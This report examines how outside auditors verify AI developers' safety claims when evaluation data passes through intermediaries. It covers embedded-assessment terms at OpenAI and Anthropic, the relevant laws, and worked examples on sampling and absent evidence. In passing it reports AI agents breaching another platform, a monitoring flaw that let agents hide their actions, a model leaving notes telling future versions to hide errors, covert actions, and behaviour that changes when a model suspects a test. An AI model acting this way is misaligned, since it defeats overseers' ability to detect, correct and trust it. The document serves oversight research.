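# Verifying AI developers' safety claims when auditors see evaluation data only through an intermediary

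## Safety claims, evaluation data and the intermediary

AI developers regularly make statements about how safe their models are, for example that a model refuses to help with weapons, that a monitoring system catches misbehaving software agents, or that the company followed its own testing policy before a release. Such a statement is a safety claim if it could turn out to be true or false. The evidence for it is usually in the developer's own test records, which outsiders cannot freely inspect. An auditor is a person or body outside the developer that checks the claim and reports a verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this job as rigorous third-party verification based on deep, secure access to non-public information. Auditors usually get that access through an intermediary, which can be a person or a thing, and what the intermediary lets through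 limits how reliable the verdict can be.

Embedding evaluators inside AI companies is a new practice. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has since opened its systems to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other groups, on terms that vary a good deal.

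### One claim and three parties

Suppose a developer announces that its new model refused 990 of 1,000 requests for help with making a chemical weapon. The company's safety team ran the test and keeps the transcripts on company servers. An insurer hires an auditor to check the figure. She cannot browse the servers, so a member of the safety team sends her a spreadsheet of scores and a folder of 100 transcripts, all of which show refusals.

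That folder could have come from a model that refuses 99% of the time, or from one that refuses half the time if an employee picked 100 good transcripts. The selection could also have happened without anyone lying. The employee may have left out a batch of runs from an older version of the safety filter because they honestly believed those runs did not count.

### What evaluation data contains

Evaluation data means all the records behind a safety claim. For the refusal test it would include:

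- the prompts, from which an auditor can tell whether the requests were hard to refuse or easy;
- the transcripts of what the model wrote in reply and, if it had tools, what it did with them;
- the score for each transcript;
- the grading code that turned transcripts into scores (a crude grader might count an answer as a refusal because it opens with an apology, even if the recipe follows);
- the settings, such as the model version, its standing instructions and the filters in force;
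- the logs of all runs, among them any that the developer stopped, repeated or left out of the published figure.

Without the logs, a safety claim can be false even if every other record is genuine, because the evidence is incomplete. Completeness means that the auditor can sample from every relevant run and record. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list cherry-picking good runs among the problems that stable outside access to a model would prevent. They also describe the information that evaluators now receive about models as limited and often impossible to verify. Public documents are worse because, according to Brundage and colleagues, they rarely give the exact test conditions, and readers cannot tell from them whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

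### Why developers hold it back

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would be useful to malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Both reasons apply to evaluation data. The ten requests that the model failed to refuse in the refusal test are working attacks. Scores from an unreleased model would let a competitor work out how far ahead the developer is.

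*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence institute RUSI, tries to grade these dangers, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It rates the risk of accidental exposure as high for evaluation data and results. It gives a medium rating to the risk that the records help someone bypass a model's safeguards, or learn enough about its development to build a similar one. Overall, it places evaluation data among the least risky things a developer can share, alongside ordinary querying of the model and far below permission to modify its internals. These grades are expert opinion, and the paper describes them as indicative. Still, even though Google supported the project, the grades give little support to a developer who regards evaluation data as too dangerous to show to any auditor.

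Charnock and colleagues also mention less lofty reasons for limiting outside access, namely the staff time it takes and the damage to a company's reputation if worrying model behaviour became public. The concern about reputation is awkward for an auditor, because a developer can cite security whether its transcripts are dangerous or just embarrassing. The two sides can't always solve the problem by setting the secrets aside, either. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters, in a report that CNA published as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to assessing a model's risks.

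### Four kinds of intermediary

An intermediary is any person, body or technical system that stands between developer and auditor and selects, holds, processes or releases evaluation data. Different kinds of intermediary have different opportunities to distort what an auditor learns, whether or not they ever do so.

| Intermediary | Can select | Can alter | Can delay | Can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
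| The developer's own staff | Runs, model versions and interviewees | Original records, before any outsider has a copy | Access, until shortly before a release | Runs whose existence the auditor does not suspect |
| An independent custodian or lead auditor | Records to pass on and findings to stress | Its own summaries, and stored records if it holds the only copy | Its report, during the developer's review | Evidence under a confidentiality agreement |
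| A government body | Models and risks to examine | The detail and wording of results | Release, during official clearance | Findings that bear on national security |
| A technical system | Queries and outputs that its rules permit | Results, through faulty code or deliberate blurring | Answers, when its operator takes it offline | Raw records, by design |

The developer's staff have the strongest position because they control the original data. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, looked at six developers and found that they acted as gatekeepers, free to favour research that suited their priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. They also noted that a company could give researchers a slightly different model from the one the public uses. Some auditors now have much greater access, but staff still control part of it. OpenAI,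 for instance, will select the employees whom the evaluation group Apollo Research may interview, as Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

An independent body becomes an intermediary when other people rely on its account of records they cannot see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the highest-level conclusions are public, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduced in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions by arguing that the details could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. METR kept the right to disclose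 whether its findings depended on redacted material, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But a regulator who uses the report still has to trust that Anthropic gave METR a fair picture and that METR described it fairly.

A government can in principle compel disclosure, but a government body without legal powers depends on the developer's staff like any other intermediary. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Yet Harrington and Vermeulen reported in 2024 that the institute had been unable to get models before release, despite the developers' voluntary commitments. Policy also affects which records a government body collects. In 2025 the US government refocused its Center for AI Standards and Innovation on national security. An auditor studying emotional dependence on chatbots, for example, may find that such a body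 never collected the relevant records.

Technical systems are the least familiar kind of intermediary. Harrington and Vermeulen describe a design by Trask and colleagues in which the auditor writes test code using mock data and submits the code, the developer runs it on the real model and real data, and the auditor downloads the results. No one hand-picks transcripts, but the developer still decides which data to load, even if the code runs in a secure enclave, a hardware-protected environment whose contents the machine's operator cannot read.

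An AI model that reads records on an auditor's behalf is also an intermediary, and the auditor would need to test it like any other. After OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days on site at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones.

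### How much a pass is worth

Verifiability is the degree to which an audit would come out differently if the safety claim were false. It depends on the chance that the audit passes a true claim and the chance that it passes a false one. If these chances are close, a pass gives almost no evidence that the claim is true, however many documents the auditor has read.

Take the refusal test again. The auditor starts out 70% confident that the developer's figure is right, and a true claim would pass her audit 95% of the time. If a false claim would pass 10% of the time, Bayes' rule gives her confidence after a pass:

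(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10) = 0.665 / 0.695 ≈ 96%

Now change one number, and let a false claim pass 90% of the time:

(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.90) = 0.665 / 0.935 ≈ 71%

In the second audit, a pass raises her confidence by only one percentage point. A fail would lower it to about 54%, compared with about 11% in the first audit.

The two audits treat an honest developer identically but differ in how often they pass false claims. The auditor can't look up that rate, so she has to estimate it by asking what would have reached her if the model had failed more often than the developer says. If the sampling is random, she can calculate it. Say she draws 100 of the 1,000 transcripts herself, at random, and passes the claim if she finds no more than two failures. A model that failed 10 times in 1,000 would pass about 93% of the time, and one that failed 50 times would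 pass about 11% of the time, which is close to the good audit above.

Then let the safety team choose the 100 transcripts. Even with 50 failures on file the team has 950 refusals to pick from, so it can always produce a clean folder if it wants one. The false claim's chance of passing is now at least the chance that the team would do so, and no amount of careful reading brings it down. (The vocabulary can confuse here. Charnock and colleagues use "false negative" for a dangerous capability that a test misses. If the safety claim is that the model lacks the capability, the same error is a false pass.)

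Brundage and colleagues express a similar idea without numbers, using a scale of four assurance levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on information from the company. The auditor can rule out deception serious enough to matter only at the highest level, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible. They describe the first level as the peak of current practice, so most audits today presumably leave a dishonest developer some chance of passing.

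### Trust and relevance

METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring system in the summer of 2026 and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told them that it had since patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups said they had not verified the fixes, as The Straits Times reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI may well be right about the fixes, but its statement does not test whether they work.

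Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Formal confirmation gives the auditor a signed statement from the developer about a fact the auditor cannot test. The statement is useful because it makes someone responsible for the claim, and a company that fears the consequences of signing a false statement may be more careful.

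In the worked example, a relayer's reputation belongs in the 70% confidence the auditor holds before the audit begins, so it should not also count as a passed test. Reputation can mislead, above all if the relayer has come to serve the developer's interests (capture). In September 2026, more than 100 researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators inside AI companies be "meaningfully independent", as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

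Whether a claim is true and whether it matters for safety are separate judgements. The model may have refused 990 of 1,000 clumsy requests, while a competent chemist would have got an answer every time by splitting the same question into innocent-looking parts. One of the four claims that Apollo is to assess at OpenAI is that strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit subversion by the models. The value of that claim depends almost entirely on how strong the tests are, because an auditor could confirm from complete and authentic logs that no test elicited subversion even if the tests were too weak to elicit it from any model. OpenAI has given a related question to a different group, Transluce, which will examine the quality and coverage of the company's alignment evaluations (tests of whether models behave as intended).

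## What access auditors get under current contracts and laws

In the refusal test, the value of a pass depended mostly on who chose the 100 transcripts. The auditor can usually learn this before she starts work, because her agreement with the developer sets out which records she may see, whom she may interview and what she may publish. Her first task is to find out who makes each of those decisions.

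The terms mattered less when auditors worked mainly from outside. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the older arrangement, which began with GPT-4, in which outside teams received an early version of a model before release and tested a particular capability with their own methods. For GPT-5, the capabilities tested included deception, offensive hacking and planning laboratory work. Auditors who query a model themselves produce their own evaluation data, so they don't have to ask which of the developer's transcripts are missing, but they learn little about what happened during training or inside the company. Embedded assessment, in which outside staff work inside the developer's premises or systems, can fill that gap, but the developer then controls the building, the computers and which people the auditors can talk to.

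### Two exercises at OpenAI in the summer of 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI at first gave them only two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Investigators with two days have to focus on the most obvious records, and these three could not count on being able to follow up on their findings. The extra visits must have helped, but OpenAI decided whether to offer them.

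From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood also took part in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring system, each sending one researcher. The Straits Times reported that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff, which the nonprofits called "a deep level of access". Both had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. These precautions are consistent with a concern the newspaper also reported, that evaluators could carry proprietary information to a rival. They also require an auditor to finish any analysis of the raw records before leaving.

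The pilot's terms were much stricter on publication than on access. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to give the public only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, the two groups could not independently disclose those redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future. A regulator reading the summary therefore knows far less about the findings than OpenAI does and can't tell how much was withheld.

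The pilot's researchers assessed the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. Anyone who applies their conclusions to the current system is relying on OpenAI's account of what changed.

### What OpenAI promised in September

On 12 September, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the access an employee has, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would also provide "employee-like access". Employees within each company don't all have the same access, so the phrase is ambiguous. In a more precise October description quoted by Mother Jones, METR said evaluators would ideally get roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as staff who work on similar questions, and that this should cover the code used for training and the company's simulation tools.

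Meanwhile, on 22 September, OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle is that the company should have time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly accept such a delay because attackers can use an unpatched flaw, but it means that the public may not read about a weakness until after the company has announced that it is fixed.

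### The four agreements of November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first embedded assessors. It also sets out protocols for assessment scope, the secure on-site environment, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Each group has its own terms within these protocols. Apollo and Transluce have described theirs in the most detail, and the table compares them with those of the summer pilot. A dash means the accounts cited in this section do not give the term.

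| Term | METR and Redwood pilot, July–August | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the data | — | Apollo and OpenAI agree claims, models and periods; OpenAI may withhold items on set grounds | OpenAI grants access to selected models, evaluations and transcripts |
| Who picks the auditor's staff | Each group sent one researcher | Apollo supplies a team of six | Transluce, with OpenAI's approval |
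| Who picks the interviewees | Some technical staff were available | OpenAI; Apollo may suggest names | OpenAI approves researchers in advance |
| Who rules on further requests | — | OpenAI, for interviews with other employees | OpenAI; Transluce may appeal to executives and a board committee |
| Who pays | — | — | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Who may redact | OpenAI; the auditors could not independently disclose redactions | OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information |
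| What the auditor may publish | A broad summary | Two reports, including questions it could not assess | A report on released models only |

**Apollo Research.** Six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, or those of their successors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides this into four areas: whether training rewards subversion, whether evaluations can elicit it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

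According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo relevant code and datasets, along with the results of reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Those results will include the rewards and any available reasoning traces. Apollo can also query checkpoints, saved versions of a model from partway through training. With this access, it could look for the point at which an unwanted behavior appeared and check whether the reward encouraged it, neither of which is possible for an auditor who sees only the finished model.

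Apollo's access covers only the claims, models and periods that it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may also withhold material because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, though it has promised not to withhold data just because they are unfavourable. Apollo will find it hard to check whether OpenAI keeps that promise, because if OpenAI withholds a log on security grounds, Apollo cannot read the log to see whether security was the real reason.

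OpenAI also controls most of Apollo's contact with OpenAI staff. Apollo can suggest names for OpenAI's list of interviewees, but it must send follow-up questions about confidential information through the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so under these terms the employee cannot discuss a concern with them privately.

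To publish something it learns in a permitted conversation, Apollo needs either a signed statement from OpenAI or independent proof. Without such proof, OpenAI can keep the fact out of the report by declining to sign, but the terms that thezvi quotes let Apollo disclose the refusal publicly and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Apollo calls its rights to explain the conditions of its work "meta-transparency" and regards them as an essential part of the pilot.

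In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The headline attributes the complaint to Apollo, but according to the article's summary, the main warning came from researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety research group, who said Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. Apollo had already announced in November that its access would be limited. The article is weak evidence that OpenAI changed the terms after signing, and the warning could apply to the original terms.

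Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task). The work starts in early December, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and run some of their own tests on the models. They will also see selected evaluations, a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe enough.

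Transluce sees only selected evaluations. If OpenAI chose to show only its best ones, Transluce could describe them accurately and still give readers too favourable a picture of the whole set. Transluce can ask for more during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Readers can use that record to spot refusals that matter, but it is less help with evaluations that Transluce never heard of and so never requested.

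When Transluce and OpenAI disagree over access or redactions, Transluce goes first to its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or raise the matter with the committee directly. This lets Transluce bypass an obstructive manager, but the committee is part of the foundation that controls the company, so an appeal stays within OpenAI's structure. Transluce does not describe any right to take a dispute to an outside arbitrator.

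Transluce has editorial control of its report, but it cannot publish results about internal-only models. If the internal model deceived users far more often than the released ones, Transluce could tell the committee, which will receive the unredacted findings, but the public report would cover only the released models. A public report that finds no problems is therefore no evidence about the internal model, even though Transluce will have tested it.

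The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a longer assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. OpenAI has said it will include more models and information on how evaluation results affect release decisions, but Transluce notes that the details are not final.

**METR.** METR will look for misaligned behaviour in a single reinforcement learning run, the largest OpenAI has conducted, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. This scope is narrower than Apollo's, but METR has more freedom within it to set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments. thezvi quotes OpenAI's promise that METR may sample relevant checkpoints, records of the model's attempts during training and evaluation, and records from the systems that monitor for misalignment.

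If METR can sample from the entire run, this is close to the good version of the refusal test. But a verdict on one run is weak evidence about the others, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face breach as its example. The two have preliminarily agreed on another assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but as of November they had not settled its scope.

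Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its researchers will monitor training runs, help debug unwanted behaviour and try to improve alignment. They will publish some findings, but their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but helping to fix a training run is not obviously the same as checking claims about it for outsiders.

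### Whether this is employee-like access

The critics are right about the wording of the September pledge. Transluce, one of the four chosen groups, writes that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Nightingale founder Sydney Von Arx pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. The quoted terms are consistent with her second point, since OpenAI promises Apollo and Transluce conversations with researchers but does not mention any in its description of METR's assessment.

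Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, wrote that in his last week there he had seen outside auditors negotiating over small improvements to access. He had asked colleagues why such talks were necessary, given Altman's public commitment. Balesni has an obvious grievance with the company, but his account fits the agreements that followed, which gave each assessor different terms.

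In response, OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and can obtain company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims.

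Ahmad's argument is reasonable for some claims. METR doesn't need Slack to count how often a model cheated in a training run if it can sample the whole run. Slack and unplanned conversations matter much more for claims about conduct, such as whether staff followed the testing policy or a manager overruled a warning. They also matter when an auditor doesn't yet know what to ask. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots", and employees chosen by the company are less likely to do so. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, so the missing access limits both which claims auditors check and how thoroughly they check them.

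### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic has agreements with METR and with Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture. Reuters described METR's access at Anthropic as employee-level. No assessor has described the November terms at OpenAI as giving that much access.

METR also has the right to say whether its findings at Anthropic depended on redacted material, which goes further than the terms of the summer pilot at OpenAI. This right can matter as much to outside readers as an extra week of on-site access, because it lets them learn which conclusions they have to take on trust.

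Until the field agrees on a standard for such access, "embedded" and "employee-level" describe it only roughly. Someone comparing two audits should compare each term in the table above.

### What the law adds

These contracts all depend on the developer's consent. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary and which no court can enforce. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

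According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, which it says include independent assessments of its safety controls. That is plausible, because a commitment to independent assessment does not specify how many models the assessor sees or who selects the interviewees, so a company could meet it with a six-week pilot. Altman's pledge was more demanding, and thezvi noticed that OpenAI's post cites the accord without mentioning the pledge.

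The European Union's AI Act goes further, but it gives the power to a public authority, the European Commission. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks from the most capable models that could have large effects across the Union. It may request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses access risks a fine. Auditors whom the Commission appoints therefore have legal backing that auditors at OpenAI lack under the November agreements, but the Act does not extend this backing to auditors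 hired by an insurer.

The Act's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models deals with private evaluators more directly. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. The two main exceptions are for models that are similarly safe to one that has already passed an assessment, and for signatories that searched early for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any. The second exception makes some sense because few groups are qualified. An auditor judging a company that relied on it should ask how widely the company searched and what terms it offered, since evaluators may turn down work that gives them too little access.

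American states have mostly relied on disclosure. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. These documents give auditors claims to test and sometimes a record to compare with the company's own, but they don't entitle auditors to see evaluation transcripts.

Two California bills from 2025 focused on auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have allowed the state's attorney general to designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers that held a certificate would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out certain audits. Legislators often rewrite such bills, so an auditor would need to check the current text and status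 of both before relying on either.

None of the contracts and laws described here requires all audits to go through a single intermediary. OpenAI chose four groups and says it will continue to work with several. The original SB 813 allowed more than one certifying body and left certification optional. The European Commission comes closest to a compulsory intermediary, because a provider cannot refuse it in favour of a friendlier evaluator, but its powers do not stop the provider from opening the same records to someone else. An auditor told to accept a particular custodian's selection of the data should therefore ask which clause or statute requires it. If the requirement is company policy, she can negotiate or decline the job.

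## Breaking a safety claim into parts that evidence can test

An auditor who has negotiated good terms still has to know which records to request, and that depends on exactly what the developer claims. OpenAI's announcement, quoted by thezvi, presents the four areas of Apollo's assessment as four claims: training did not reward subversion, strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit it, models have not attempted it in internal use, and the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

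Apollo Research asks only whether evaluations can elicit subversion. OpenAI's version is that *strong* evaluations don't elicit it, which is a claim about the tests as well as the models.

### Six parts of one claim

The claim about strong evaluations has at least six parts, and each needs its own evidence.

A grader can't count subversion directly, so the developer has to pick something countable to stand for it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Apollo counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted task-relevant information. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% after OpenAI taught its o3 model to reason about a set of anti-scheming rules before acting. The drop is good evidence about covert actions, but how much it shows about scheming (pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda) depends on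 how well covert actions stand for scheming. To judge this, the auditor needs the definition of a covert action, the prompts and the grading code. An intermediary could make a false claim look true by altering scores, or by supplying a grader that reads only the model's final answer and ignores its tool use.

The auditor must also know which model produced the transcripts, so she needs a record that ties each one to a particular saved version and the settings used. The settings matter because a filter or a standing instruction can make a bad model look good. An intermediary could substitute a safer version, or show tests of the finished model when the claim covers earlier ones. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much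 earlier in development. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that even the outside investigators of that breach could not query the main model involved and had to study it through records of what it had done.

To check how often the behaviour occurred, the auditor needs the number of failures and attempts, broken down by type of test. Suppose ten test environments of equal size give an overall subversion rate of 0.4%. Every environment could have a rate near 0.4%, or nine could have no failures and the tenth a rate of 4%, which would be more worrying. A summary that gives only the average wouldn't distinguish these cases or show how bad the failures were. OpenAI says that rare but serious failures remained in its study after the training, so the auditor needs the full transcript of every failure. Summaries can also leave out bad cases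 unintentionally. For example, the AI agents' analyses of the Hugging Face breach often omitted key details.

A rate can be correct for the reported runs but wrong for the model, so the auditor also has to check whether the developer counted every run. If a test provokes subversion in half of its runs, a team that runs it five times has about a 97% chance of getting at least one clean run to report. The evidence for this check is the log of all runs, but an intermediary could omit runs from the log, or keep a full log and pass on only selected transcripts. The auditor could receive the same files in both cases.

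The auditor needs to know how the test performs on a model already known to misbehave to judge whether it could have found subversion. If the test misses the problem there, failing to find it in other models is no evidence that it is absent. An intermediary could select easy tests, or leave out the trial in which a test missed a known problem. At OpenAI, Transluce mainly handles this part.

Last, the result has to support the conclusion. If a developer trained the model on the test, or on something close to it, good behaviour on the test would be weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley, chief of staff at the AI safety group Palisade Research, who said that only training data and evaluation logs can show whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of resistance to shutdown. An intermediary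 who withholds the training data can therefore give auditors a false impression even if it doesn't alter any transcripts.

### What would prove a claim false

The same six questions apply to other claims, but different records could disprove each claim. The table covers Apollo's four claims and two other common kinds of claim, a refusal rate and a statement about company conduct.

| Claim | What would prove it false | Records the auditor needs | How an intermediary could hide the problem |
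|---|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training episodes in which subversion earned a higher reward | Training tasks, rewards, grading code, records of changes to the run | Omit the tasks with faulty rewards |
| Strong evaluations do not elicit subversion | One genuine transcript of subversion, or evidence that the tests are weak | Prompts, transcripts, settings, logs of all runs | Select weak tests, or substitute a safer model |
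| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | One genuine attempt | Logs of all internal sessions, with or without an alert | Pass on only the alerts that staff judged serious |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | A subversive episode that the monitors missed | Raw reasoning, monitoring code, results of planted attacks | Summarise the reasoning, or omit the missed attacks |
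| The model refuses 99% of weapons requests | A clearly lower rate in a fair sample | The full set of requests, transcripts and scores | Select refusals, or alter the scores |
| Staff followed the testing policy before release | A required test that staff skipped or ran too late | Dated test logs, approvals, internal messages | Alter dates, or withhold the messages |

Unlike a claim about what a model did, the claim about training is about a cause. OpenAI has published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and misaligned behaviour from users, as UA.News also reported. Such notes are evidence that subversive behaviour appeared during training. To find out whether training rewarded it, an auditor would have to compare the rewards in episodes with notes to the rewards in similar episodes without them. She couldn't do this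 if the intermediary sent only the alarming episodes.

OpenAI's claim about detectable reasoning concerns what would happen if a model turned subversive, so logs of past behaviour alone cannot settle it. If the monitors find no subversive reasoning in the logs, there may have been none, or they may have missed it. The auditor has to create examples, for instance by getting a model to hide its aims, and count how many the monitors catch.

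According to the announcement that thezvi quotes, the first stage of Apollo's work includes access to OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviours they flagged. Flagged behaviours alone would be weak evidence for the claim about internal use, because they exclude any attempt the monitors missed. Access to the monitoring systems helps more if Apollo can also sample unflagged sessions.

### Why absence is the hardest thing to show

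Three of OpenAI's four claims are that something did not or does not happen. The decisive evidence about such a claim would be a record that disproves it, and an intermediary acting for the developer has a reason to withhold that record. By contrast, if a developer claims that its monitor caught a particular attack, one authentic record can support the claim, and the developer has good reason to provide it.

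Rare behaviour is hard to detect even if everyone is honest. Suppose a model attempts subversion once in 10,000 sessions. A test of 1,000 sessions would contain no attempts about 90% of the time, while a million sessions of ordinary use would contain about 100. If an auditor draws 1,000 sessions at random and finds all of them clean, she can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above roughly 0.3%. There could still be up to about 3,000 attempts in a million sessions. If she would recognise only one attempt in five, she can rule out only rates above about 1.5%.

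More sessions may not fix this, because models may behave differently in tests than in use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes evaluation awareness, the ability of a model to tell a test from real use and adapt its behaviour. In Apollo's work with OpenAI on o3, researchers removed passages from the model's written reasoning in which it considered that it might be in a test, and covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, covert actions fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor who counted covert actions only while the model suspected a test would therefore underestimate the rate. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the fall from 13% to 0.4% in its anti-scheming result may also have come from the model getting better at recognising tests.

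Reading the model's reasoning can reveal suspicion of a test only if the model writes that suspicion down. Anthropic used probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, on its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, against 0.8% in which the model mentioned it, according to Apollo. Another Anthropic method, which turns internal activity into text, showed such signs 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned a test. These figures depend on how well each method reads the model's internals, and they measure awareness of tests, not subversion. They still weaken any argument that a model has no hidden thoughts because its written reasoning shows none, so OpenAI's claim about detectability needs a better argument.

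### Levels of access

If what a model writes can mislead, the obvious remedy is to let the auditor look inside it. Charnock and colleagues sort such access by how deep it goes. With black-box access, an auditor sends queries and reads the outputs, sometimes along with the written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each word. White-box access covers everything, including the ability to retrain the model. Charnock and colleagues treat information about the model as a separate matter, and time as another, then combine access and information into three levels:

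- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which they think might suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk;
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a release with a significant jump in capabilities;
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a step change in capabilities or a release decision that depends on the audit.

The EU code of practice asks for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to the code's phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. They based the levels on published work and discussions with experts, so the levels are more useful as a vocabulary for negotiating access than as evidence that AL2 catches false claims that AL1 misses.

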